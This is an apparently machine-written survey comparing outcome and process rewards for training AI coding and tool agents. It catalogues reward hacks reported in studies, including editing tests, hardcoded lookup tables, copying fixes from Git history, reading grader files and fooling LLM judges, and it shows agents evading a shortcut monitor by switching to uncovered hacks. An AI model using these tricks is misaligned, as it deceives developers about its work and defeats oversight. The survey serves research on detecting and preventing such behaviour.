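# Outcome rewards and process rewards in training AI agents: how each is hacked, and which leads to less hacking

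## Outcome rewards, process rewards and how each can be hacked

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by scoring its attempts at a task and making whatever it did in high-scoring attempts more likely. The score is called the reward. In agentic RL, developers use this method to train language models that act as agents, working through a task over many turns with tools such as a file editor or a test runner. A developer can reward an agent once for the final result (an outcome reward) or score the individual steps (a process reward). Agents can earn either kind of reward in ways the developer did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. The hacks differ because each kind of reward fails to check different things.

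### A bug fix in forty turns

Suppose an agent has to repair a calendar library that returns wrong dates in leap years. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines a task as a desired end state plus a checkable criterion for completion. Here the end state is correct dates, and the criterion is passing a test suite.

The attempt takes 40 turns, which is an ordinary length. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, Roitman (2026) puts agents' tasks at 10 to more than 100 tool calls. In each turn, the model writes its reasoning and an action, and the environment returns a file's contents, a test report or an error. The full record of actions and responses is the trajectory. Suppose the model finds the right file in turns 1 to 10, pursues a mistaken theory about time zones in turns 11 to 24, undoes that work in turn 25, fixes the faulty leap-year rule in turn 34, and uses the remaining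 turns to re-test and tidy up.

A step is the unit that a grader scores. In mathematics it is usually a line of reasoning, and in an agent task it is one turn. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the field has no principled way to decide where a step begins and ends. Scoring code line by line adds noise, while scoring whole functions makes the feedback sparser.

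| | Outcome reward | Process reward |
|---|---|---|
| What it scores | The repository after turn 40 | Each of the 40 turns |
| Form | One number, $R$ | Forty numbers, $r_1, \dots, r_{40}$ |
| Usual grader | A verifier, here the test suite | A human, a trained model, a prompted model or a rule |
| What it leaves out | How the agent got there | Whether the bug is gone |

The verifier can be a short program that runs the tests and returns 1 if they all pass and 0 if they don't. Steps are harder to grade, since there is no test suite for whether the agent opened a sensible file. Human labellers can grade them, but this is slow and expensive. A developer can instead train a process reward model (PRM) to predict a label for each step. The labels may come from humans or from sampling, where the developer restarts the agent many times from the end of, say, turn 10 and uses the share of restarts that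 succeed as the label for that turn. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes its step labels for mathematical proofs from the formal proof checker Lean. A prompted judge, which is a general language model given grading instructions, needs no step labels. Some steps can be graded with only a rule. The training set-up in *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a scientific agent model, penalises any message with a deterministic fault, such as a malformed output or an invalid tool call.

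### How one reward reaches forty turns

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a training method that scores each attempt against other attempts at the same task. The model makes $G$ attempts, which earn rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$. Every token $t$ (a word or piece of a word) that the model wrote in attempt $i$ then gets the advantage

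$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

The update raises the probability of that token in that context if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. With an outcome reward, the right-hand side doesn't depend on $t$, so every token in an attempt, and therefore every turn, gets the same credit.

If the agent attempts the leap-year bug eight times and passes the tests twice, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one −0.58. In the attempt above, the fourteen turns on time zones get +1.73, the same as turn 34, which repaired the bug. If another attempt found the fault but ran out of turns before fixing it, all its turns would get −0.58, including those that found the fault.

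Credit assignment is the problem of working out which steps deserve credit for the result. Over many groups, some of the error cancels out, because pointless detours appear in failed attempts as well as successful ones. Chen and colleagues also cite work showing that GRPO's group normalisation does a little step-level credit assignment as a side effect. Still, they conclude that giving every step the same credit systematically misattributes success and failure, and that a single final reward becomes less informative as tasks get longer.

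GRPO also has a process version, which normalises each step score against all the step scores in the group. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and every later one. Turn 12 can now score badly while turn 34 scores well, though turn 12's advantage still includes the scores of later turns. Summing is one of several ways to combine step scores, and the method used affects which hacks are rewarded.

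### One hack of each kind

Suppose that by turn 30 the agent has not found the fault. It opens the test file and changes the expected dates to the wrong ones that the library already returns. The suite passes and the reward is 1. This is outcome hacking, which means passing the final check without doing the task. GRPO can make it worse when the task is hard and the test file is writable, because the hack may be the only attempt that passes. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from that group. If only the attempt that altered the tests passes, its advantage is +2.65, the highest value possible in a group of eight with pass-or-fail rewards.

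The reward could instead come from a prompted judge that, in place of the test suite, scores each turn for careful engineering. The agent might then run the existing tests, most of which have nothing to do with leap years and already pass, write that it wants to be sure nothing has broken, and rerun them for a dozen turns without editing anything. Each turn looks diligent and scores well, but the bug is still there. Earning high step scores without making progress on the task is called step hacking. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports a real case in video editing, where step rewards rose while outcome rewards fell. A step hack can also span several turns, none of which looks wrong alone.

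*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) separates reward gaming, where the agent exploits a badly specified reward, from reward tampering, where it interferes with the process that computes the reward. An agent that edits the tests is tampering, while one that re-runs them to convince a gullible judge, or hardcodes the dates they check for, is gaming. Better grading can in principle prevent gaming, but to prevent tampering the developer has to keep the grader where the agent cannot alter it. The developers of the Beam model did both, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). They ran each submitted patch in a separate environment, so that changes to the agent's own workspace could not carry over directly into the verifier. A model-based judge then examined the patches that passed, and any it classed as successful hacks got zero reward.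 The report does not give the number of hacks that got past these defences.

In principle, any useful reward can be hacked. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy reward unhackable if raising the expected proxy score can never lower the expected true reward. They proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies (every way of choosing actions, including at random), two reward functions can meet that condition only if one of them is constant. Training explores a small part of that set, so the theorem does not predict how often a given agent will hack. Because the theorem applies to both test suites and step judges, it is more useful to compare how much hacking remains under each.

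### Telling hacks from mistakes, and counting them

An agent that spends forty turns on time zones and fails the tests has failed without hacking the reward. An agent that fixes the rule for 2024 but leaves it wrong for 2100 has made an honest error, and is still rewarded because the tests don't check 2100. The final result alone can't distinguish this second agent from one that edited the tests, but the steps each took can.

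| Attempt | Bug really gone? | Tests pass? | Step scores | Route | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the leap-year rule | Yes | Yes | High | Edits the faulty function | Success |
| Fixes 2024, leaves 2100 wrong | No | Yes | High | Edits the faulty function | Honest error |
| Changes the expected dates | No | Yes | Mixed | Edits the tests | Outcome hacking |
| Re-runs passing tests | No | No | High | Repeats itself with no edits | Step hacking |
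| Chases time zones throughout | No | No | Low | Searches in the wrong place | Plain failure |

Not every unearned pass is a hack, which matters when reading published numbers. Chen and colleagues describe an audit of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues from GitHub. Of the patches that had counted as successes, 32.67% involved a solution already given in the issue report or its comments, and another 31.08% passed only because the tests were too weak. Removing both groups lowered one leading system's success rate from 12.47% to 3.97%. These passes were unearned, but an agent that reads the fix in the issue thread it was told to read has not obviously hacked anything.

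The working measure for comparing reward designs is total hacking, the share of trajectories that gain reward by outcome hacking, step hacking or both. Attempted hacks that earn no reward don't count. If 10 trajectories in 100 are outcome hacks, 15 are step hacks and 5 of those are both, total hacking is 20%. A study that measured only the outcome hacks would show only that total hacking is at least 10%.

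To find how often an agent hacks its reward, we need four measurements on the same trajectories: true success, verifier success, step scores and the agent's actions at each turn. True success has to be judged by something the agent was not trained against, such as hidden tests or expert review. Comparing it with verifier success identifies the unearned passes. Step scores show where the agent received process reward. The record of actions lets us distinguish an honest error from a hack, and a useful re-run from one that only pads the step score. It also lets us catch an agent that fixes the bug but pads its step score along the way, which a measure of true success alone would miss.

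An agent trained only on outcome rewards cannot commit step hacking, because pointless re-runs earn it nothing. An agent trained only on process rewards likewise gains nothing by altering the tests. A study that measures only the kind of hacking a design rules out will therefore make that design look better than it is.

### From word problems to agents

The comparison between outcome and process feedback began in mathematics. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) trained models on grade-school word problems and found that the two kinds of feedback led to similar rates of wrong final answers. Reducing reasoning errors from 14.0% to 3.4% required feedback on each step, or a reward model that had learned to imitate that feedback. A right answer from bad reasoning resembles an outcome hack, but the study did not test whether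 the models were exploiting the check. The paper suggested, as a rule of thumb, using outcome feedback where "a reliable and complete evaluation metric is available" and process feedback elsewhere.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) made the stronger case for process supervision. The OpenAI team trained reward models with either outcome or process supervision on the harder MATH dataset, and process supervision did better at every amount of data they tried. Their best process-supervised model, trained on 800,000 human step labels, solved 78% of a representative subset of the test problems. This shows that step labels made the reward models better at judging mathematics. But the reward models were never used to train the model that wrote the solutions, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model trained against them would learn to exploit them. OpenAI's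 announcement, *improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, added that nobody knew how far the findings would apply beyond mathematics.

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, did so well with rule-based outcome rewards that most later work copied it. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (He, Mu and colleagues, 2025) reports that interest in process rewards then declined, and lists reduced accuracy and vulnerability to reward hacking as weaknesses of trained PRMs. Agents have revived the interest, because a single outcome reward gives little guidance over a task of forty turns. But PRMs for agents can be hacked too. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) reports "clear signs of reward hacking" in an agent trained against a PRM that had learned from 10,000 rollouts (sampled attempts).

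### Why the surveys disagree

Three recent overviews reach different conclusions about which kind of reward is easier to hack. Zheng and colleagues rate outcome reward models the most resistant to hacking, because they rest on ground truth, and consider process reward models more susceptible to padding. Roitman's comparison table has the opposite ratings, with outcome models "easier to hack" and process models "harder to hack". Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that rewarding the final state in long agent tasks leaves the intermediate steps unconstrained, and they recommend verifying individual tool calls.

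The evidence behind the first two ratings is thin. Zheng and colleagues measured how much lengths vary in a dataset of human-labelled mathematics, and found a standard deviation of 71.7 tokens for steps and 50.6 for whole trajectories. They infer that step signals are noisier and so easier to pad. They may be right, but no model in their analysis was trying to earn a reward. Roitman's table has no supporting data. Wang and colleagues draw on documented cases of agents hardcoding expected outputs, or calling a search tool and ignoring what it returned. These cases show that outcome hacking happens, but not how much step hacking the recommended fix would cause.

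Much of the conflict arises because the sources are discussing different graders. Zheng and colleagues treat rule-based rewards as separate from outcome reward models, and they rank badly specified rules as the most exploitable of all. A test suite is arguably a rule-based reward, so their praise for outcome models may not apply to the reward in the leap-year example. Roitman writes that deterministic, rule-based rewards substantially reduce hacking compared with learned reward models, but warns that models can still exploit edge cases and memorise tests. The "easier to hack" entry is therefore best read as describing learned models that see only a final answer.

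Which reward is easier to hack depends on the grader. For a mathematics problem with a known answer and a checker the model can't tamper with, an outcome reward is hard to fool about the answer, and a PRM that gives high scores to long, confident steps is easier to hack. For a coding agent that can write to its own test file, the outcome reward is easier to hack, and a simple step rule that penalises any edit to the tests would stop that particular hack. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also distinguishes between learned and programmatic graders. A PRM is a learned verifier and can be gamed like any other learned model, whereas a programmatic check on a step tests a stated condition. Programmatic checks can't cover everything, though, since no program can check whether a particular turn was a good idea.

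When graders have to use judgement, the direction of their mistakes may matter more than their average accuracy. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tested this with permit-or-forbid policy rules, which are simple enough that every step can be checked exactly. Training against step graders that erred towards approval produced hacking, while graders that erred towards rejection only weakened the training signal. The largest model had 4 billion parameters and the main quantitative result comes from one family of tasks, so the finding needs repeating on real agents. In the bug fix, a grader that errs towards approval would reward the twelfth re-run of a passing test. One that errs towards rejection would sometimes fail to reward a useful re-run, and the agent would learn more slowly.

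## Agents rewarded only for the final result

When only the final result earns reward, all hacking is outcome hacking. Two benchmarks from May 2026 measure how much of it occurs and whether it increases with task length. Both test finished models, though, and most of the companies that trained those models haven't published the rewards they used. The evidence from training itself consists of one controlled experiment and developers' accounts of their own runs, which rarely include hacking rates.

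### Programs that pass only the visible tests

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, asked coding agents to write 30 programs from scratch. The smallest is a JSON parser, about 1,500 lines long in the reference version, and the largest is an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agent gets a written specification and a set of visible tests, each of which exercises one feature. The researchers keep back a second set of tests that combine the same features. For an SQL database, the visible tests check SELECT, JOIN, GROUP BY and HAVING one at a time, while a held-out test might join two tables, group the result by a joined column and then filter it. The "reward hacking gap" for a program $c$ is

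$$\Delta(c) = s_{\text{val}}(c) - s_{\text{test}}(c)$$

where $s_{\text{val}}$ is the share of visible tests that the program passes and $s_{\text{test}}$ the share of held-out tests. The specification already requires every combination in the held-out set, and the reference program passes both sets. The researchers therefore treat any positive gap as a sign that the agent worked to the tests instead of the specification.

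The experiments used three coding agents: Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode with several other models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6. In about 2,000 runs, an outer loop had the agent revise its program repeatedly, and two of the three kinds of loop favoured the version that scored best on the visible tests. This search resembles training on an outcome reward but isn't the same, because no model's weights changed.

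Nearly all the agents came close to a perfect visible score, whatever the size of the program, but their held-out scores varied much more. The largest gap was 21 points among programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those of 25,000 lines or more, where a program passed every visible test and no held-out one. The paper's abstract says the gap grows by 28 points for every tenfold increase in code size. The body gives 27 and applies this figure to the 90th percentile (the gap that the worst tenth of runs exceed), so it describes bad runs rather than typical ones. The average gap also rose with size. The fit is loose, with an $R^2$ of 0.21, and lines of code measure the length of the finished program, not the number of turns the agent took to write it.

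The most blatant hack came from Codex on the C compiler task. It ran the visible test programs through the copy of GCC already on the machine, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table, and submitted a "compiler" that looked up each answer. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search replaced it with the table because the table scored higher on the visible tests.

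Such exploits were rare. Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs and found that far more of the gaps came from what they call feature isolation. In one SQL database, the code for JOIN and the code for GROUP BY each worked alone but shared no information, so the program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones. The researchers count this as reward hacking but say the agent did not do it deliberately. Under the definitions in the previous section, much of it would be honest error. Even the genuine compiler had a gap of 10 points. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a separate C compiler under human supervision and without any use of SpecBench. That compiler had a gap of 14.5 points, almost entirely because it accepted invalid programs.

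The gap therefore measures how far the visible tests overrate a program, but it doesn't show what share of runs involved hacking. Even an agent making an honest attempt would do worse on the held-out tests as programs grew, because larger programs have more interactions between features. Weaker models had larger gaps, which fits lack of skill at least as well as it fits hacking. SpecBench gives good evidence that test suites of this kind are less reliable for larger programs, but it doesn't show that deliberate exploits become more common.

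Showing the agent better tests did not consistently narrow the gap. When the researchers added feature combinations to the visible set and left the held-out set unchanged, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database, rose by 25 points on the C compiler, and barely changed on several other tasks.

The paper's appendix includes an earlier study by the same team that varied the length of the search instead of the size of the program. Agents had to speed up GPU kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on graphics chips. The team counted a kernel as a hack if it ran faster in isolation but did not speed up a full training workload. The share of hacks rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. Some of that rise may only reflect more kernels beating the isolated benchmark, and a legitimate optimisation can also fail to speed up a larger system.

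### Exploits in multi-step tool tasks

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, looked for hacks directly in the logs of each agent's actions. The agents had a command line and a Python interpreter, and worked on tasks such as cleaning data and training a model on it, tracing a fault through server logs, or making a program faster. Each of the four task families has six steps, which an agent can do separately or in chains where later steps need files from earlier ones. The environment contains the kinds of shortcuts that Thaman says are common in public benchmarks, such as grading scripts that the agent can read.

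In one log task, OpenAI's o3 noticed a metadata file meant for the grader, found the answers in it and copied them out. This took two tool calls, while the honest method took about eight. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that checked submissions and saw that the script never loaded the trained model, so it submitted an empty model file with invented accuracy figures.

Fixed rules sorted the logged actions into six categories of exploit, and a separate grader recomputed the correct answers. The exploit rate roughly measures total hacking, but it includes some attempts that earned no reward, such as trying to crash the grader, and misses exploits the rules don't recognise.

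Across 13 models, the exploit rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Skill at the tasks doesn't explain the spread. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 succeeded about equally often, at 88.5% and 87.9%, but o3's exploit rate was 11.8%, compared with 0% for Opus.

Thaman suspects that RL makes models more likely to exploit their tasks. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and pretraining data, but DeepSeek trained V3 further mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by RL alone. V3's exploit rate was 0.6%, against R1-Zero's 13.9%. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google show the same pattern, with higher rates in those that rely more on RL for reasoning. However, the two DeepSeek models differ in all their training after pretraining, and Thaman calls the result an association, not a clean test of RL. The samples are also small. The design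 implies about 275 scored runs per model, so V3's rate represents roughly two exploits. That is too few to produce the non-zero rates that the paper lists for V3 in all four task families. The overall difference is large enough to be credible anyway, but the breakdown by family deserves little weight. The comparison also includes no matching model trained on process rewards, so it can't show whether outcome rewards are worse than any other kind.

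Exploits were more common in longer chains. Rates were low for chains of one or two steps, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five and then levelled off. Thaman attributes the jump to the fifth step. In every family, this is the first step that the grader checks against data the agent can't see, while the agent can verify its own work on the earlier steps. On this account, longer chains lead to more exploits only because they include a step where the agent can't tell whether it has succeeded. But chains of much simpler tasks showed a similar trend at lower rates, so length may have some effect of its own.

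A second comparison kept the same shortcuts but made the honest work harder, with more data, tighter budgets and extra hidden checks. The median honest solution went from 12 tool calls to 23. Exploit rates rose in all 13 models, from 13.9% to 22.3% for R1-Zero and from 0% to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. Chance could explain any single increase from zero, but not the pattern across all the models. This is the best evidence in either benchmark that hacking grows as honest solutions get longer, although length was not the only difference between the versions.

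Thaman also tested four changes to the environment, each alone and then all together.

| Change to the environment | Average exploit rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Random file names or codes that must carry through from step to step | 5.2% |
| Checks that the agent really did each step | 4.4% |
| No access to metadata and other files the task doesn't need | 4.1% |
| Grader outside the sandbox, with strict parsing and protected files | 3.8% |
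| All four | 0.8% |

The success rate hardly changed, at 83.2% before hardening and 82.8% after. Agents that lost their shortcuts mostly did the work instead. Nobody retrained the models for this test, so it doesn't show what they would have learned from training on the hardened version.

### What developers found in their own runs

Most accounts of hacking during training involve tasks built from public software projects. *Coding or Cheating?*, a 2026 paper on frontier coding models, describes how these tasks are usually made. Developers take a real bug report and its fix, reset the code to a point before the fix, and reward the agent if its final version passes tests that failed before the fix and passed after it. If they forget to delete the later history from Git, the system that records every change to the code, the agent can look up the fix there.

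During RL, a model at Poolside, a company that trains coding models, gained 20% over a weekend on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of coding tasks. Its score of about 64% would have topped the leaderboard, but its results on other benchmarks hadn't jumped. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin) reports that the agent was searching the Git history for the official fix. When the team deleted the later history, the agent downloaded projects from GitHub instead. Blocking GitHub was difficult because the set-up and grading software needed it and agents have good reasons to read other projects' code. Once it was blocked, agents tried web archives, the code host Bitbucket and package registries, with some attempts failing. Explicitly telling agents not to copy solutions reduced the hacking but didn't end it. The account gives no rates, and it describes benchmark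 runs, so it doesn't establish how much reward the model had earned by the same methods in training.

*Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes similar behaviour during training. The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model with an outcome reward on bug-fixing tasks from the SWE-smith dataset. Agents found the official fix in the Git history or fetched the original source code from GitHub or through Python's package installer. The team then hid the Git history and blocked all network connections except to approved services. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models copied finished code from build folders left in their environments.

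Copying a fix and fooling the tests need different defences. *One to More, More to One* (2026) separates solution leakage, where the agent obtains the real fix, from verifier exploitation, where it tampers with the tests or the system that runs them. Held-out tests can catch an agent that has altered the visible tests, but not one that has copied the official fix. That fix is correct and passes everything, so a measure like SpecBench's gap would be zero for this hack. Only the record of the agent's actions shows that it did not work out the fix itself.

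Agents can also hack tasks that are graded by a language model instead of a test suite. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes RL experiments in a simulated smartphone, where agents handle messages, calendars and contacts. On search tasks, only the agent's final message to the user counted, and a language model judged whether it matched the correct answer. The agent learned to fill its messages with increasingly complex strings of code, which contained no useful answer but led the judge to approve them. Adding a general check on message style stopped this.

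The improved Gaia2 checker agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 trajectories, and 99% of those it passed were real successes. But the trajectories came from agents that had not been trained to beat the checker. A judge can be accurate on ordinary answers and still approve the rare kind of nonsense that agents learn to produce in training, so accuracy on such a sample is weak evidence of how well the checker would work as a reward.

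### Training on hackable and ordinary tasks

The developers' accounts don't settle whether an outcome reward teaches hacking in general or only when the tasks allow it. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) reports a relevant experiment, though the paper is mainly about whether training a model to follow a written constitution protects it from later bad incentives. The researchers started with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and also trained versions of it on constitutions with a rule against gaming evaluations.

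They then gave the models 50 steps of RL on coding tasks with known loopholes. In some programming problems, for example, the model could see and edit the tests. As a control, they gave two of the constitution-trained models the same number of steps on SWE-smith bug fixes, restoring the original tests before grading so that edits to them earned nothing. Both kinds of training rewarded the final result.

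The study measured hacking with ImpossibleBench, whose tasks have tests that contradict the instructions. No correct solution can pass, so every pass is a hack. On Impossible-LiveCodeBench, which uses short programming problems, the two models hacked 52% and 13% of the time after training on hackable tasks, compared with 0.5% and 6.4% after ordinary training. On Impossible-SWEbench, which uses repository bugs, ordinary training reduced both models' hacking rates from their starting levels. Training on hackable tasks also raised the original gpt-oss-20b's rate on Impossible-LiveCodeBench from 3% to 38%, though this model had no ordinary-training control.

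So outcome rewards don't inevitably make a model hack more. But the comparison is limited because each model had only one ordinary training run, all the models were versions of one 20-billion-parameter model, and the two sets of tasks differed in subject as well as in how hackable they were. Ordinary training also raised one model's hacking rate from 23% to 30% on School of Reward Hacks, a set of mostly non-coding tasks in which the model can game a stated scoring rule, and made both models lie more often on a test of honesty.

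Calling the control tasks ordinary is also a problem, because they come from SWE-smith, the dataset on which He and colleagues caught agents fetching the official code. Restoring the tests prevents tampering, but it would not stop an agent from copying a fix out of the repository's history. ImpossibleBench would not reveal this habit either, since the official fix, like every other correct solution, fails its altered tests. The result is therefore good evidence that ordinary training didn't teach these models to cheat to pass faulty tests, but only weak evidence that it taught them no hacks.

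### Are the tasks to blame?

The two most controlled comparisons both suggest that the tasks affect how much agents hack. Khursheed and colleagues kept the kind of reward the same and found that hacking depended largely on what the models practised on. Thaman removed most exploits by changing the environment while keeping the models the same. Where a developer can close the shortcuts and test everything that matters, an outcome reward needn't lead to much hacking.

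Long tasks make both conditions hard to meet. An agent that works for hours usually needs tools, files and often a network connection, and it can find the answer through any of them. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports deleting later Git history from every task, then searching for remaining exploits and finding many that the clean-up had missed. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, likewise calls such clean-up insufficient on its own and adds monitoring during training. Testing everything that matters is no easier, as the mixed results from SpecBench's extra tests show.

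Outcome rewards also make any remaining loophole more harmful. As honest work gets longer and fails more often, hacks make up more of the attempts that pass, and GRPO reinforces them more strongly, as in the leap-year example. This would explain why exploit rates rose on Thaman's harder tasks even though the shortcuts were the same. The effect on training is still an inference, because none of these studies compared how often agents learned to use the same loophole when trained on short and long tasks.

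The loophole and the outcome reward are therefore both to blame, because the loophole makes the hack possible and the reward gives it full credit. Adams and colleagues at Poolside decided that fixing tasks would not be enough for agents with web access, and that "outcome based reward alone ceases to be a sufficient metric". They proposed penalising agents for how they reach a result, which requires someone to decide what counts as cheating. In one example, an agent that had to reproduce an image-rendering program found a similar program on its author's website and used it as inspiration. The team could not dismiss this as cheating, because programmers ordinarily look for solved problems that resemble their own.

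## Test rewards with a penalty for shortcuts seen along the way

A developer has to specify what cheating looks like in order to penalise it. Alibaba's Qwen Team did this in *The Verification Horizon*. A test suite supplied the reward, and a monitor searched each trajectory for known shortcuts and reduced the reward when it found one. On three versions of SWE-bench, passes that used a known shortcut almost disappeared. However, the team also used the monitor to count hacks, so any hack it missed counted as honest work. Experiments on smaller models show that using the same monitor for training and measurement can conceal a lot of hacking.

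### The shortcuts Qwen's agents took

The team trained Qwen-Turbo, one of Alibaba's own models, to fix real bugs from GitHub. Before training, it deleted any Git history later than the official fix and cut off the network in tasks that didn't need it. An automated review then labelled trajectories on the training tasks for seven behaviours that could lead to an unearned pass. Overall, the model passed 59.99% of the time.

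| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate when it occurred | Attempts that did this and passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting the patch to the visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% | 15.5% |
| Mining the repository's history | 21.11% | 56.55% | 11.9% |
| Shaping the patch to suit the evaluator | 8.78% | 56.39% | 5.0% |
| Tampering with the evaluation harness | 8.25% | 41.47% | 3.4% |
| Looking up a fix outside the environment | 7.03% | 61.69% | 4.3% |
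| Retrieving a solution artifact, such as the finished patch | 4.32% | 72.34% | 3.1% |
| Tampering with the tests' expected results | 3.69% | 47.29% | 1.7% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. One attempt can show several behaviours, so the rows can overlap.

Only two shortcuts, retrieving a solution and looking up a fix, were associated with above-average success. The team concluded that cleaning up the environments had removed much of the benefit of the other shortcuts, and that the remaining danger came from agents that actively search for the answer.

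The figures are not enough to support that conclusion. An agent may tamper with the harness only after its honest attempts have failed, so tampering could substantially improve its chances and still be associated with a below-average pass rate. To find out whether tampering helps, the team would have to compare attempts at the same task with and without it. The frequency of each shortcut also matters. Harness tampering appears in slightly more passing attempts than solution retrieval does, and fitting the patch to the visible tests appears in about five times as many.

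Some of these labels also cover ordinary work. For example, programmers read a project's history to learn why the code was written as it was, and an agent that does the same may learn nothing improper once the later commits are deleted. The table therefore counts suspicious behaviour, only some of which is outcome hacking.

### How the monitor changes the reward

During training, the team logged each agent's commands, network requests, Git operations, file accesses and final patch. The monitor compared this log with a list of patterns, each specifying the evidence to look for, the leak it would indicate and how to respond. The patterns covered actions such as searching for the original pull request (the proposed code change that contained the official fix), opening the upstream project's changes and querying commit hashes. When an attempt matched a high-risk pattern, the team applied a penalty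 to individual tokens.

Suppose the agent in the leap-year task finds the calendar library's pull request in turn 12, copies the fix in turn 13 and passes the tests. A token-level penalty can reduce the reward for only those two turns, though the paper's main text doesn't specify which tokens lose reward or how much.

The monitor can only subtract reward, like the penalty-only rules some developers use for tool calls, so this design rules out step hacking. The remaining hacks are outcome hacks that the monitor misses or penalises too lightly.

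The log records the agent's actions but not its written reasoning. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues warn in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that penalising a model's written reasoning can make that reasoning less informative.

A fixed list would go out of date as the model discovered new shortcuts, so after each stretch of training the Qwen researchers sampled recent trajectories, favouring those that had passed the tests or triggered the monitor. A reviewing agent searched them for unfamiliar shortcuts, and the team added any that recurred to the list for the next round of training. Reviewing passing attempts is important because a new kind of hack would first appear in those that hadn't triggered the monitor.

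### Clean and hacked passes

The team calls an attempt *resolved* if it passes the tests. A resolved attempt is *hacked resolved* if it triggers the monitor and *clean resolved* if it doesn't. The clean and hacked rates therefore add up to the pass rate.

| Benchmark | Clean resolved, without → with monitor | Hacked resolved, without → with monitor | All passes, without → with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
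| SWE-Bench Verified | 36.49% → 64.98% | 41.35% → 0.70% | 77.84% → 65.68% |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 50.73% → 66.33% | 23.76% → 0.84% | 74.49% → 67.17% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 33.43% → 50.27% | 20.61% → 0.13% | 54.04% → 50.40% |
| Average | 40.22% → 60.53% | 28.57% → 0.56% | 68.79% → 61.09% |

The ordinary pass rate fell on all three benchmarks, so a developer who looked only at test results would have chosen the model trained without the monitor.

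The paper's introduction credits these gains to the monitor and a separate quality judge, but the comparison behind them is between training with and without the monitor. The quality judge removes training tasks whose instructions are unclear or whose tests don't match the instructions. The team tested it on another version of Qwen-Turbo, where it improved scores on SWE-Bench Multilingual and SWE-Bench Pro but made little difference on SWE-Bench Verified. They didn't report hacking rates for that experiment, so these results don't show how much the judge reduces hacking.

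Clean performance dropped sharply late in training in the unmonitored run, but not in the monitored run. The unmonitored run's test pass rate could stay high despite the drop because more of its passes came from shortcuts. The late drop therefore explains part of the 20-point difference in clean passes.

Some of the difference also comes from how a clean pass is defined. If an agent copies the official fix, the attempt counts as a failure even if the agent could have repaired the bug alone. Among attempts that didn't trigger the monitor, the unmonitored model passed 75% on SWE-Bench Verified and the monitored one 66%. On SWE-Bench Pro the figures were 48% and 50%. A 20-point rise in clean passes therefore isn't a 20-point rise in skill. The unmonitored model isn't necessarily the better programmer, though, since it may have taken shortcuts mainly on the harder bugs. Running both models with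 the shortcuts blocked would be a fairer test of skill.

The comparison appears to involve only one training run of each kind, which is risky because results can vary a lot between runs. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026), for example, the same direct penalty kept hacking low in two runs and failed in a third. Still, an average fall from 28.57% to 0.56%, repeated across three benchmarks, is too large to dismiss as noise in the evaluation.

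### Hacks outside the monitor's list

The more serious problem is that the monitor determines what counts as a hack. Suppose the leap-year agent learns to avoid the pull request and instead installs the library's newest release and copies the corrected function from it. If no pattern covers package downloads, the monitor counts the attempt as clean. A hacked rate of 0.56% could therefore mean that the model almost stopped cheating, or that it switched to methods the patterns don't cover.

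Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, set up a case in which this switch would be visible. They trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles that require combining given numbers to reach a target, using each number once. The model returned its solution along with a test function, and got full reward if the solution passed that function. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, by deleting the check that each number appears only once, or by substituting an easier puzzle. The researchers deliberately set up the monitor to catch every always-passing test and none of the other hacks.

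With a penalty for flagged attempts, the model stopped using always-passing tests. Instead, it learned to delete the check on the numbers, and did so in about 26% of attempts, up from 1.6% before RL. The monitor would have detected no hacking. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference.

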